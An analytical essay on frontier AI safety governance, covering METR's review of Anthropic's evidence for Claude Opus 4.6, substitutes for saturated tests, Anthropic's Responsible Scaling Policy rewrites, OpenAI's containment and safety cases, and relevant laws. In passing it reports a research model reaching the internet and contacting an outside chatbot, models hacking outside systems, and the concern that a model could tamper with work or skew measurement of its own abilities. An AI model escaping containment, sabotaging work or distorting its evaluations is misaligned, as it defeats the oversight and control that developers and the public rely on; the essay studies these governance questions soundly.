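### What METR thought of the evidence

METR examined this argument in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026). It agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to show this. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on that evidence alone.

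The most serious problem with the survey was its answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which all 16 people would have chosen even if each had privately put the chance at 40%. Even a unanimous result could not have shown that the chance was below the 4.8% cut-off from the earlier example, or below any other figure under 50%.

METR also criticised the wording. Staff could see from the survey's title and opening that the company would use it to rule the threshold in or out, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see" within three months. Because of its own trials, METR doubted that people can judge how AI affects their work. It pointed out that AI could speed up research dramatically without fully automating it, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction.

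Anthropic contacted only the people who had given worrying answers, so it could correct a mistaken "yes" but not a mistaken "no". Some of the other eleven may have imagined a harder threshold than the real one. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone, though it had read only summaries of the conversations. It also learned that one of the five never directly answered the question a second time, so "none of the participants" was inaccurate. METR described this as counting a missing response as a negative one, and expected Anthropic to correct it.

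METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. By then the public had also used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had largely automated a dangerous field of science. Anthropic could not have known this when it released the model.

Anthropic had better evidence than its survey. Its staff had found many real research tasks that Opus 4.6 failed but that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. Because the threshold required *full* automation, those failures were direct evidence that the model had not reached it. METR considered examples of the model's mistakes, along with other material that Anthropic shared privately, meaningful but insufficient evidence. A list of substitutes written in advance might have ranked a systematic study of such tasks first and the survey well below it.

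In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi had similarly concluded in February that Anthropic was right to release the model under level 3 safeguards, but that its process was breaking down and might not lead to the right decision next time.

### A promise that did not depend on the threshold

Anthropic had partly prepared for this when it released Opus 4.5, by promising to write a "sabotage risk report" for every future frontier model clearly more capable than that one. Each report assesses whether the model might tamper with the work or decisions of the organisation using it in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Writing these reports would let the company comply with its policy "without making difficult calls about edge cases" near the threshold.

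For a model over the threshold, the policy required level 3 security and a written argument that the company had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels. Opus 4.6 already had level 3 security. On February 10, 2026, shortly after the launch, Anthropic also published the sabotage report, while maintaining that the model had not crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report mostly presented its evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places.

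This was a sensible use of an unconditional promise, because writing a report is a small burden compared with halting development. The company would have wasted some staff time if the model was below the threshold, but would at least have done the analysis its policy required if the model was above it. The promise did not settle whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold. It also gave no information about the next threshold, dramatic acceleration of AI progress, where the policy required at least level 4 security, and few companies would promise that level of security for every new model.

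The promise also had its own trigger, since it covered only models that "clearly exceed" Opus 4.5. Comparing two models is usually easier than comparing one with a danger that nobody has observed, but saturated tests make it harder. On SWE-bench Verified, a common software benchmark, Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% and Opus 4.5 scored 80.9%. Anthropic wrote the report, though a company that wanted to avoid writing it could have cited that result.

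Anthropic has since used comparison to assess a model's risk too. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relies partly on the finding that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed. Comparing a model with a *more* capable one avoids the problem known in drug trials as biocreep, in which small differences add up over a series of comparisons. But a company can't assess its most capable model this way.

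### Choosing between substitutes

Each of the available substitutes has a different weakness, so their order matters as much as their quality.

| Substitute | Time to a result | Cost | How a company could distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder automated tests | Days, once built | Low per run, but high to build | Weak prompts or tools, convenient tasks |
| Staff surveys | Days | Very low | Wording, choice of staff, selective follow-up |
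| Human trials | Months | High | Small samples, unskilled participants |
| Outside assessors | One to two months | Moderate | Withholding information, blocking publication |
| Incident data | Months after release | Low | Poor monitoring, unreported incidents |
| Compute or calendar triggers | Immediate | Low to check, but many false triggers | Disputed estimates of "effective" compute |

Harder tests are quick to run, but they can saturate within months, as METR's enlarged suite did. Their results also depend heavily on elicitation. When speeding up low-level code, Opus 4.6 reached 190× with Anthropic's standard tools and 427× with an experimental set. Anthropic equates these results to slightly under eight hours and more than 40 hours of expert work, respectively. It published both figures, but a company could easily publish only the lower one. Under time pressure, Anthropic also used Opus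 4.6 to debug the software that ran its evaluations. It acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the measurement of its own abilities, but judged the risk small for this model.

Human trials come closest to the harm that a misuse threshold describes, but they are slow, and small ones may not be able to rank similar models. In Anthropic's trial with biology experts, Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, although it did better on the company's set of biology tasks. The newer model may have been a worse assistant, or the difference may have been chance. Trials are more useful for checking every year or so whether the quick tests still predict anything than for deciding whether to release a model.

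Outside assessors can combine several kinds of evidence and have less reason to favour a release. METR began its formal review of the automated research argument on March 6 and delivered it on April 27. By then Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, that the review did not cover. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, but it did not use that right and redacted nothing. A faster approach is to assess companies on a regular schedule instead of waiting for each report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot of this approach, which assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a single month.

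Someone also has to request the outside assessment. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. The trust had not requested a review of the August report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026).

Incident data are informative only if a dangerous model would probably have caused a visible incident by now. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model can automate research, and a 90% chance that users would have noticed within three months if it could. Three months without a report lowers the 20% to 2.4%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that a model could help a novice build a biological weapon, but only a 5% chance that such a model would lead to a detected attack in its first three months. Three months without a detected attack lowers the 20% only to about 19%. METR's reliance on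 public experience was therefore reasonable for automated research, but the same argument would be very weak for biological weapons. In both cases the evidence arrives after release, when the public is already exposed to any danger.

With a compute or calendar trigger, a company might promise to apply certain safeguards to any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, or to every model released after a set date. These triggers do not measure danger, so they cannot saturate. Anyone can check a date, and computing power is fairly easy to count. But as training methods improve, a developer needs less computing power to reach the same ability, so a fixed limit gradually becomes too lenient. "Effective compute" corrects for better methods but requires judgement again.

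Anthropic's first policy used both kinds of trigger to decide when to run tests. After finishing one round three days late, the company doubled the interval from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed work. A date is hard to misinterpret, but the company that sets it can easily change it. Because these triggers need no evidence about the model, they work best as the default at the end of the list.

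### A model clause

A fallback clause for an AI company could be quite short:

A company could write its fallback procedure as follows. Once any of its models scores above a test's rule-out line, that test stops counting as evidence that a model is below the threshold. The company then uses these substitutes in order: a random sample of real tasks of the kind the threshold describes, a controlled trial or anonymous survey with a pass mark published beforehand, and an outside assessor's own tests. It moves to the next substitute only if it cannot complete the current one or an outside reviewer finds the current one unreliable. The reviewer, whose findings the company cannot block, decides whether the chance that the model is over the threshold is below 5%. The company must obtain this decision before it releases the model. If it does not, it applies the safeguards for that threshold until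 the reviewer accepts a better result.

A score above the threshold might mean that the test is too easy or that the model is dangerous. No one has to decide which before applying the clause, because in either case the test can no longer show that the model is safe.

For Anthropic, the clause would have taken effect one model earlier than the survey of 16. Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 on the research projects, just above the 0.6 line, so the company would have needed a substitute in November 2025. It had not written a full argument about misalignment for Opus 4.5, and might have had to delay the model's release to write one. It would then have had more than two months to prepare the substitutes for Opus 4.6.

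The random sample of real tasks might have shown whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. Suppose a true replacement would fail 5% of the tasks such a researcher handles routinely. If Opus 4.6 had failed five of 20 randomly chosen tasks, a true replacement would have had only about a 0.3% chance of failing at least that many. The reviewer would still have had to ask whether better tools would have prevented the failures, given how much the experimental tools had improved the code results.

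If the reviewer had found the sample unreliable for that reason, the survey would not have helped, because its lowest answer could not support a figure below 5%. METR's review would have come too late, and it relied partly on evidence from after the release. The default would then have applied, requiring level 3 security, which Anthropic had, and a written argument about misalignment, which it published within days of the launch. So the clause would probably have delayed Opus 4.6 by less than a week. Anthropic would also have had to record that it had *not ruled out* the threshold, instead of announcing that the model had not crossed it. If METR was right about the risk, this would have been a false trigger that caused very little disruption.

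The clause would be much harder to follow at the next threshold, where the default was at least level 4 security, meant to stop states from stealing a model's weights. Executives would have a strong reason to avoid that requirement by setting the rule-out line high or choosing a sympathetic reviewer. They could also rewrite the policy, as Anthropic did on February 24, 2026, two weeks after publishing the sabotage report.

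## Replacing fixed thresholds with arguments and published reports

A company whose tests have become ambiguous can keep its promise and add a default rule or a fallback procedure, or it can give up the fixed trigger and promise to explain its decisions instead. Anthropic took the second approach on February 24, 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Anthropic had already moved in this direction in October 2024, when it stopped tying safeguards to tests chosen beforehand because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. Version 3.0 still lists thresholds but drops most of what Anthropic had promised to do on reaching them.

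### The promise that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic had described its earlier commitment as one "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The company had to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, and hold a model back if it could not. Version 3.0 dropped both that promise and the default rule of treating a model as over a threshold unless Anthropic could show otherwise.

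Anthropic kept the level 3 safeguards against chemical and biological weapons it had used since May 2025, and promises to maintain or improve them. The rewrite therefore mainly affects future models, whose dangers might require protections that nobody has built. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make such a model safer. But the policy no longer requires it to pause, whatever it finds, except in two situations involving its rivals.

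### Anthropic's three reasons

In its announcement, Anthropic blamed a "zone of ambiguity" around its thresholds, an anti-regulatory political climate, and safeguards that no company could achieve alone. The argument from ambiguity has five steps:

1. Anthropic meant the thresholds partly to persuade others. When a model crossed one, the company would apply safeguards and use its evidence to urge other companies and governments to act.
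2. Some models came close to a threshold, but neither the quick tests nor the slow wet-lab trial could show whether they had crossed it.
3. In these cases Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, as a precaution.
4. A company that is unsure about its own model cannot make a strong case that the whole industry should act.
5. The thresholds therefore did little to create agreement about the risks.

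The second step is well supported. The fourth is more doubtful, because OpenAI applied similar safeguards to ChatGPT Agent two months after Anthropic applied its own to Claude Opus 4, on equally inconclusive evidence. Anthropic lists the spread of biology filters among its policy's successes. Uncertain evidence was apparently enough for companies to adopt cheap safeguards, though it did not lead governments to require expensive ones.

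The third step undermines the argument as a reason for dropping the promise. Anthropic did not know whether Opus 4 was dangerous, and it protected the model because its policy required this when in doubt. Ambiguity explains why the thresholds failed to persuade outsiders, but it is not a reason for Anthropic to stop applying a default rule to itself.

The political argument was that the federal government now favoured competitiveness and growth over safety. That was a fair description in February, but seven months later six AI companies signed a safety accord at the White House. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, presents the accord as the government's response to "the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet", in which models had broken into outside systems. Visible accidents seem to have influenced the government more than any capability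 threshold had.

For the third reason, Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which grades the security of model weights from level 1 to level 5. Level 5 is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers, and RAND called it "currently not possible". A company that had promised level 5 would have to stop at the relevant threshold and wait, perhaps for years. But Anthropic recommends security roughly at RAND's level 4 for its most dangerous category of model. The example shows that the old promise might eventually have become impossible to keep, but not that the next step was impossible.

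The table separates the premises that depend on untestable triggers from those that do not.

| Anthropic's premise | Would a reliable test solve the problem? |
|---|---|
| Tests cannot show whether a model has crossed a threshold | Yes |
| Uncertain results do not persuade governments or other companies | Partly, because they can ignore clear results too |
| The federal government puts competitiveness first | No |
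| One company cannot build the strongest safeguards alone | No |
| A halt by one company might not reduce the total risk | No |

A reliable test would have made the last two problems more urgent. If a test had clearly shown that a model was over the threshold, Anthropic would have had to stop, because it could not have disputed the evidence. Its best reasons for dropping the promise would therefore apply even if every trigger were easy to test.

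### Whether a halt by one company reduces the risk

The argument depends mostly on the last premise. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the one that paused will lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

Let *a* be the yearly chance that the company's own models cause a catastrophe, and let *b* be the extra chance that its halt would create elsewhere, for example because customers moved to less careful rivals. A halt reduces the total risk if

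*a* > *b*

Suppose three companies each add one percentage point of risk a year. If one of them halts, the total rises only if the risk from each of the other two grows by more than 50% as a result. If the company that halts is safer than its rivals and was adding only 0.2 points, the total rises if the risk from each rival grows by more than 10%.

Anthropic's argument is therefore most plausible for a careful company with careless rivals close behind it, and least plausible for a company whose model has a dangerous ability that no rival can match, since that company is creating the risk itself. Nobody has measured *b*, and a company that wants to continue has a reason to estimate it generously.

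### Plans, recommendations and rivals

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks every leading developer should do. The table shows three of the four categories in the July 2026 version.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep the level 3 protections or better | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
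| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend protections at least as strong to more uses | The same argument for well-resourced teams, probably with security near RAND's level 4 |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Research into much stronger security, central records of AI development, alignment assessments | The same argument even for leading states and for malicious insiders, up to the chief executive |

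Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation in the first row, but says it cannot guarantee the safety of AI as advanced as that in the third. Its detailed goals are in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, and it calls them public goals rather than hard commitments. The company will grade its own progress and "strive to avoid" weakening a goal simply because it could not reach it.

The recommendations call for a "strong argument" instead of a fixed list of tests and controls. Anthropic had found such lists too rigid, but it concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good argument. Its 2024 policy also relied on an argument, the "compelling case" that a model was below the threshold. If that argument failed, Anthropic had to apply the next level of safeguards, whereas now it has to report that it falls short of its own recommendation.

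It still promises to delay a model in two situations. Both apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those over its threshold for automated AI research:

- **Anthropic is in the lead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
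- **Its competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

A weaker clause covers individual precautions. If a competitor adopts a significantly better one that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, the company will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay anything.

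In the most likely situation, which falls between the two, several companies are close together and at least one has weak or unknown safeguards. Anthropic then has no duty to delay. Uncertainty alone can also remove that duty. Suppose Anthropic had four close rivals and were 90% sure that each one's precautions were adequate. If those judgements were independent, the chance that all four were adequate would be only about 66%, which is hardly strong evidence.

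These clauses are also conditional commitments, and their triggers depend on other companies' unreleased models and private safeguards. Anthropic can test those even less well than its own models, and it acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information. When Anthropic is unsure about its rivals, these clauses allow it to continue development, whereas doubt about a model led to more safeguards under the 2024 policy.

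OpenAI's April 2025 framework also has a competitor clause, but its default is the opposite. Safeguards stay in place unless a rival develops or releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements if it has rigorously confirmed what the rival did and judges that lowering them will not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

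Under this clause, the safeguards stay in place if it is unclear whether the conditions have been met, and a rival's release is much easier to observe than its plans. The clause is therefore better suited to weak evidence. But OpenAI decides whether it has met the conditions, and they would still allow it to lower its standard to just above that of a single careless company.

### Risk Reports

The main new duty in version 3.0 is to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. For each threat, Anthropic must describe the evidence about what its models can do, the safeguards in place and the risk that remains. It must say whether it thinks a model has crossed a threshold in its industry recommendations, whether the company meets the matching precautions, and why the benefits justify the risk. If it departs from practices described in one report, it must normally explain the change in the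 next.

Because the schedule is not tied to releases, Anthropic has to publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For models used only inside the company, it has 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that a model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

A detailed report lets outsiders check a developer's reasoning. METR could find the missing survey answer in the case for Claude Opus 4.6 because Anthropic had published its reasoning and shared more of it privately. If Anthropic had announced only that the model was below the threshold, the mistake would have stayed hidden. Anthropic also promises to say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model seems to add little to the risk from rivals' models.

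But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and how to respond to it. Their decision needs explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only if it depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other companies' models. This approval requirement is a real check on the excuse a company under competitive pressure is most likely to use.

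External review is compulsory only when a report covers a model over the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has redacted so much that an outside researcher could not meaningfully judge the report's conclusions. If Anthropic concludes that its model is below the threshold, no external review of that conclusion is required. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to close this gap by requesting a review.

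When a review takes place, the terms are fairly strong. The reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve the choice. Anthropic asks the reviewers for public comments within 30 days and does not restrict what they publish, apart from confidential information. They may say they disagree with the report or its redactions, but they cannot delay a model.

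### Critics and defenders of the rewrite

Critics argue that a promise to hold back a model matters only if the company still keeps it when holding back becomes difficult. By its own account, Anthropic dropped its promise before reaching the levels where the requirements would become very hard to meet alone. A smaller precedent came in May 2025, when the company first applied its level 3 security standard and, in the same month, removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers the standard had to stop. It explained that theft by an employee mattered less because its biological scenario depended on many people getting around the model's filters.

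That explanation is reasonable, as are several others in the policy's changelog. Some changes, such as the trust's new power to request reviews, made the policy stricter. Critics argue that a company that can revise its promise whenever it has a good reason will usually have one. The people who judge the reasons also stand to gain. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

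Some critics suggest checking such revisions by asking what the company would have promised several years ago if someone had shown it today's results. Nobody can answer with certainty, but if the company would clearly have called for a pause, it should have to explain what it has learned since then, other than that pausing is costly.

Anthropic's defenders can reply that the company could have written requirements it already met and announced full compliance, because it had left the safeguards for level 4 and above largely undefined. The company considered this and rejected it as contrary to the spirit of the policy. It instead published recommendations that it does not promise to follow, which lets readers see the gap between what it recommends and what it does, and an honest report of high risk is more useful to a government than a test designed so that the company would pass.

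Defenders can also point out that companies sometimes pause work when no threshold requires it. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model reached the internet. That pause lasted less than two weeks and followed a breach that nobody disputed, so it is weak evidence of whether a company would accept a long halt because of ambiguous test results.

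The defenders are right that candour is better than an easy threshold, but Anthropic could also have kept the default rule for safeguards it was able to build alone and made only the duty to halt depend on its rivals. Its argument about collective action supports changing the duty to halt, but none of its three reasons supports giving up the default for those safeguards, a rule that had worked for Opus 4.

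### Safety cases at OpenAI

OpenAI has also turned towards written arguments, while keeping its thresholds. Four weeks after OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and doubted that AI could soon match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

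In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company handles a model in three stages: research in isolation, use by staff, and release to the public. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), each move to the next stage requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or cancel the release.

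This arrangement avoids the problem of an untestable trigger because the trigger is an event. A company can tell that it is about to give a model to its staff without running a biology test. The remaining difficulty is judging whether the argument is good enough, and OpenAI has not published a standard of proof for that.

Some claims in such an argument are at least easier to test than a claim that a model lacks an ability. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on containment and monitoring, because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. It can measure how quickly its monitors detect a breach and how quickly it can stop a model. On September 20, the monitoring system detected the model's contact with an outside chatbot within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. But stopping the work took two and a half hours. OpenAI now says a central system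 can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

Such figures measure how well the safeguards worked against known failures, but they don't rule out a more capable model finding a new way out. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models attack the containment. This is a sensible test, but as with any failed capability test, a failed attack may only mean that the attackers didn't try hard enough.

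OpenAI's own advisory group and board committee oversee this process, so people inside the organisation decide whether the argument succeeds, as with Anthropic's Risk Reports.

### What the law requires

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. According to TensorFeed's summary, the law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk, but the law does not specify where the framework's thresholds should be or what should happen when a test is inconclusive.

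A developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law makes a promise enforceable only while the company keeps it in force. It may also encourage vague promises, since precise ones are easier to break. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the $100 million that safeguards cost in the earlier worked example.

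But the law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This prohibition suits a system of published reports because investigators can compare what a company wrote with what its own documents show it knew, even if they can never establish whether a model crossed a threshold.

Companies now often write one document for the law and another for their voluntary commitments. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both the Californian law and the EU's AI Act. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that, under this framework, a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage counts as a systemic risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers much larger harms, involving thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic also handles its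 legal duties in separate documents, which could make the promises in its voluntary policy harder to enforce in court.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. They can show compliance by signing the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories set their own risk tiers, but the tiers must be measurable and include a safety margin for uncertainty in the tests. A signatory may proceed with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. It must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model and normally update the report on its most capable models at least every six months. It must also use independent evaluators unless an exception applies.

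The safety margin partly serves the same purpose as a default-to-trigger rule, because weaker tests should require a wider margin. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to impose fines and restrict a model's sale.

The White House accord of September 29, 2026, is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: internal controls on a model's abilities and alignment, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the accord leaves open the possibility that its measures will later become law.

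| | Legal force | Who sets the thresholds | Outside check | Can an outsider keep a model off the market? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Binding | The company | None required before release | No |
| EU AI Act and code | Act binding, code voluntary | The company, with a safety margin | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Yes, the Commission |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Not specified | Independent auditor | No |

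The accord's auditor assesses whether a company's controls are working, which is a narrower question than whether a model is dangerous or the remaining risk is acceptable. A company could pass the audit by running its tests well, even if all of them had saturated.

### Who should decide

A company knows its models best and can act within hours, but it gains from releasing them. It may also ignore its own staff. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Better written arguments would not have helped if their readers were free to ignore them.

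Outside evaluators have less to gain, and METR's review of Opus 4.6 showed that they can agree with a company's conclusion and still find its evidence inadequate. But they depend on the companies for access. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has published four areas and seven principles to guide assessors, including time for OpenAI to fix problems before assessors publish. Such a delay is normal in computer security, but it becomes a problem if the company releases the model in the meantime or if it alone chooses the questions.

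A regulator can decide what happens when tests are inconclusive and apply the same rule to every company, even though it has no better test than anyone else. This would answer Anthropic's strongest argument, because a halt that binds all the leading developers would not let the least careful one take the lead. A national regulator could do this only within its own market, so foreign developers would remain a problem.

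Anthropic thinks third parties should ideally decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are adequate. OpenAI has called for mandatory national safety rules based on capability, and supports California bills on independent assessments and standards for AI auditors. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls for public institutions that can evaluate models before release. Supporting regulation does not bind either company while no such regulator exists.

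The company should write the argument, an evaluator it cannot silence should judge the evidence, and a regulator should set the standard of proof and stop any release that does not meet it. The regulator would need strict deadlines to avoid long delays, such as the roughly eight years the FDA took to settle its rules for antibiotic trials. It would also need its own technical staff so that it did not have to rely on the companies to explain what their tests mean.

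On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared standards and limits on how far AI should surpass people. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate at each successive threshold, starting with people's ability to monitor a model. OpenAI suggested setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

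Perplexity can keep improving after a model has answered every question in a biology test correctly, so it is less likely to saturate. But like computing power, it does not measure danger. Companies would also have to calculate it in the same way, on text that none of their models had been trained on. The proposal does not set the first threshold or define what would count as passing the check.

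## A disputed trigger: Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The day before, it had published a system card (the technical report that comes with a new model) in which it judged that its newest model had not met the threshold. METR had recently finished eleven weeks of work inside the company and had also found the question hard to settle.

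Anthropic set this threshold because AI that speeds up AI research could bring every other dangerous ability sooner. The dispute is partly about how fast the company is moving and partly about what the threshold means, since Anthropic rewrote it three times in 2026.

### How the wording changed

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model reached the lower threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. The higher threshold was a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. It required the effective compute of the world's most capable model to grow, or be projected to grow, by as much in one year as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024.

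The company estimated the average at 35-fold a year by multiplying 4.2 for more computing power, 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for improvements made after the main training. Two years at that pace would be 35 × 35, or about 1,200-fold, which the company rounded to 1,000.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the entry-level threshold, two weeks after calling it increasingly difficult to rule out, and kept a form of the higher one. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), this higher threshold was met once the company determined that a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, and the condition no longer referred to projected growth.

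Readers could take this to mean either that AI progress doubled or that researchers became twice as productive. In April, Anthropic explained that it meant progress and said the new wording did not significantly change the policy. That is fair with regard to productivity, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) also changed the threshold in other ways. It replaced the 2018–2024 pace with the pace the company would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to the research. With the phrase "observe or expect", it again covered what Anthropic expects as well as what it observes. The threshold could now also be met by models able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold in the policy's changelog.

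The July revision was a change too, and it made the threshold harder to meet. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a dramatic acceleration has four parts:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the pace it would expect without significant help from AI.
- That pace is also twice the fastest it has seen, over at least three generations of models, without such help.
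- It is plausible that automation explains a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, it "seems likely" to bring even greater acceleration. In April the wording had been "could".

The July wording added a comparison with the fastest past pace. Suppose progress used to run at ninefold a year, and a shortage of chips and ideas would now slow it to threefold, but AI tools keep it at ninefold. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, because two years at threefold also give ninefold. This would meet the April wording on pace but not the July wording, because the company is moving no faster than it did before.

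Anthropic explained that the slowdown from other causes might keep offsetting the help from AI, leaving no strong reason to expect a takeoff. It wants the threshold to mark the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI makes better AI in a loop, but admitted that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The reasoning is sound, but the timing was awkward. The new text took effect on July 8, one week before the date covered by the company's next Risk Report, when its estimated acceleration was close to two. Nothing in the record shows that Anthropic chose the wording to avoid the threshold, and in November it declared the harder version met, which counts against that suspicion.

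### Doubling progress and doubling productivity

The policy includes an example of what twice the rate of progress means. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. A year at double the rate has to contain two normal years of progress, and growth multiplies from year to year, so the result is 9 × 9 = 81-fold and not 18-fold. If normal growth is *g* and progress runs *k* times as fast, then

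growth in one year = *g*ᵏ

These figures are far lower than the 1,000-fold growth in the 2025 policy, in large part because the 2025 estimate included improvements made after training, which the newer example leaves out. Without those improvements, the older figures give about 12-fold growth in a normal year and 138-fold in a doubled one.

Doubling researchers' productivity would do much less. If it doubled the pace at which algorithms improve, from threefold to ninefold a year, while computing power still tripled, effective compute would grow 27-fold, one and a half times the normal pace. To reach 81-fold without extra chips, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold in a year, three times their normal pace. Even doubling the pace of algorithms would probably take more than a doubling of productivity, since researchers have to wait for experiments to run on a limited number of chips and tend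 to find the easiest ideas first.

Productivity is hard to measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were contributing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but warned that this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Anthropic had also mentioned a fourfold gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean the company would be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and giving them up for technical staff who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The essay describes a gain of that size as very unlikely.

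So an eightfold increase in code is compatible with a much smaller gain in productivity and an even smaller acceleration. The headline figures on how much code Claude writes cannot show whether Anthropic has met the threshold.

### The August report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report in August 2026. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its production systems. The company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It was less confident of this than before, partly because its task-based tests were saturating.

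The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) had been sceptical of Risk Reports, but he welcomed this one for disclosing information, "some of it rather alarming", that Anthropic could have withheld.

Because the tests were no longer informative, the argument relied on trends. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic's leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". The company was fairly confident that other factors had caused the 2025 speed-up, but it thought its models had become a key reason the faster trends were continuing.

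Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that the central estimate in the private version of the report was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. The public statement was therefore accurate, but readers could not tell from it whether the company's estimate was 1.2 or 1.97.

METR, which read both versions, calculated the figure of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. In the policy's example, that would mean 76-fold growth in a year instead of 81-fold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

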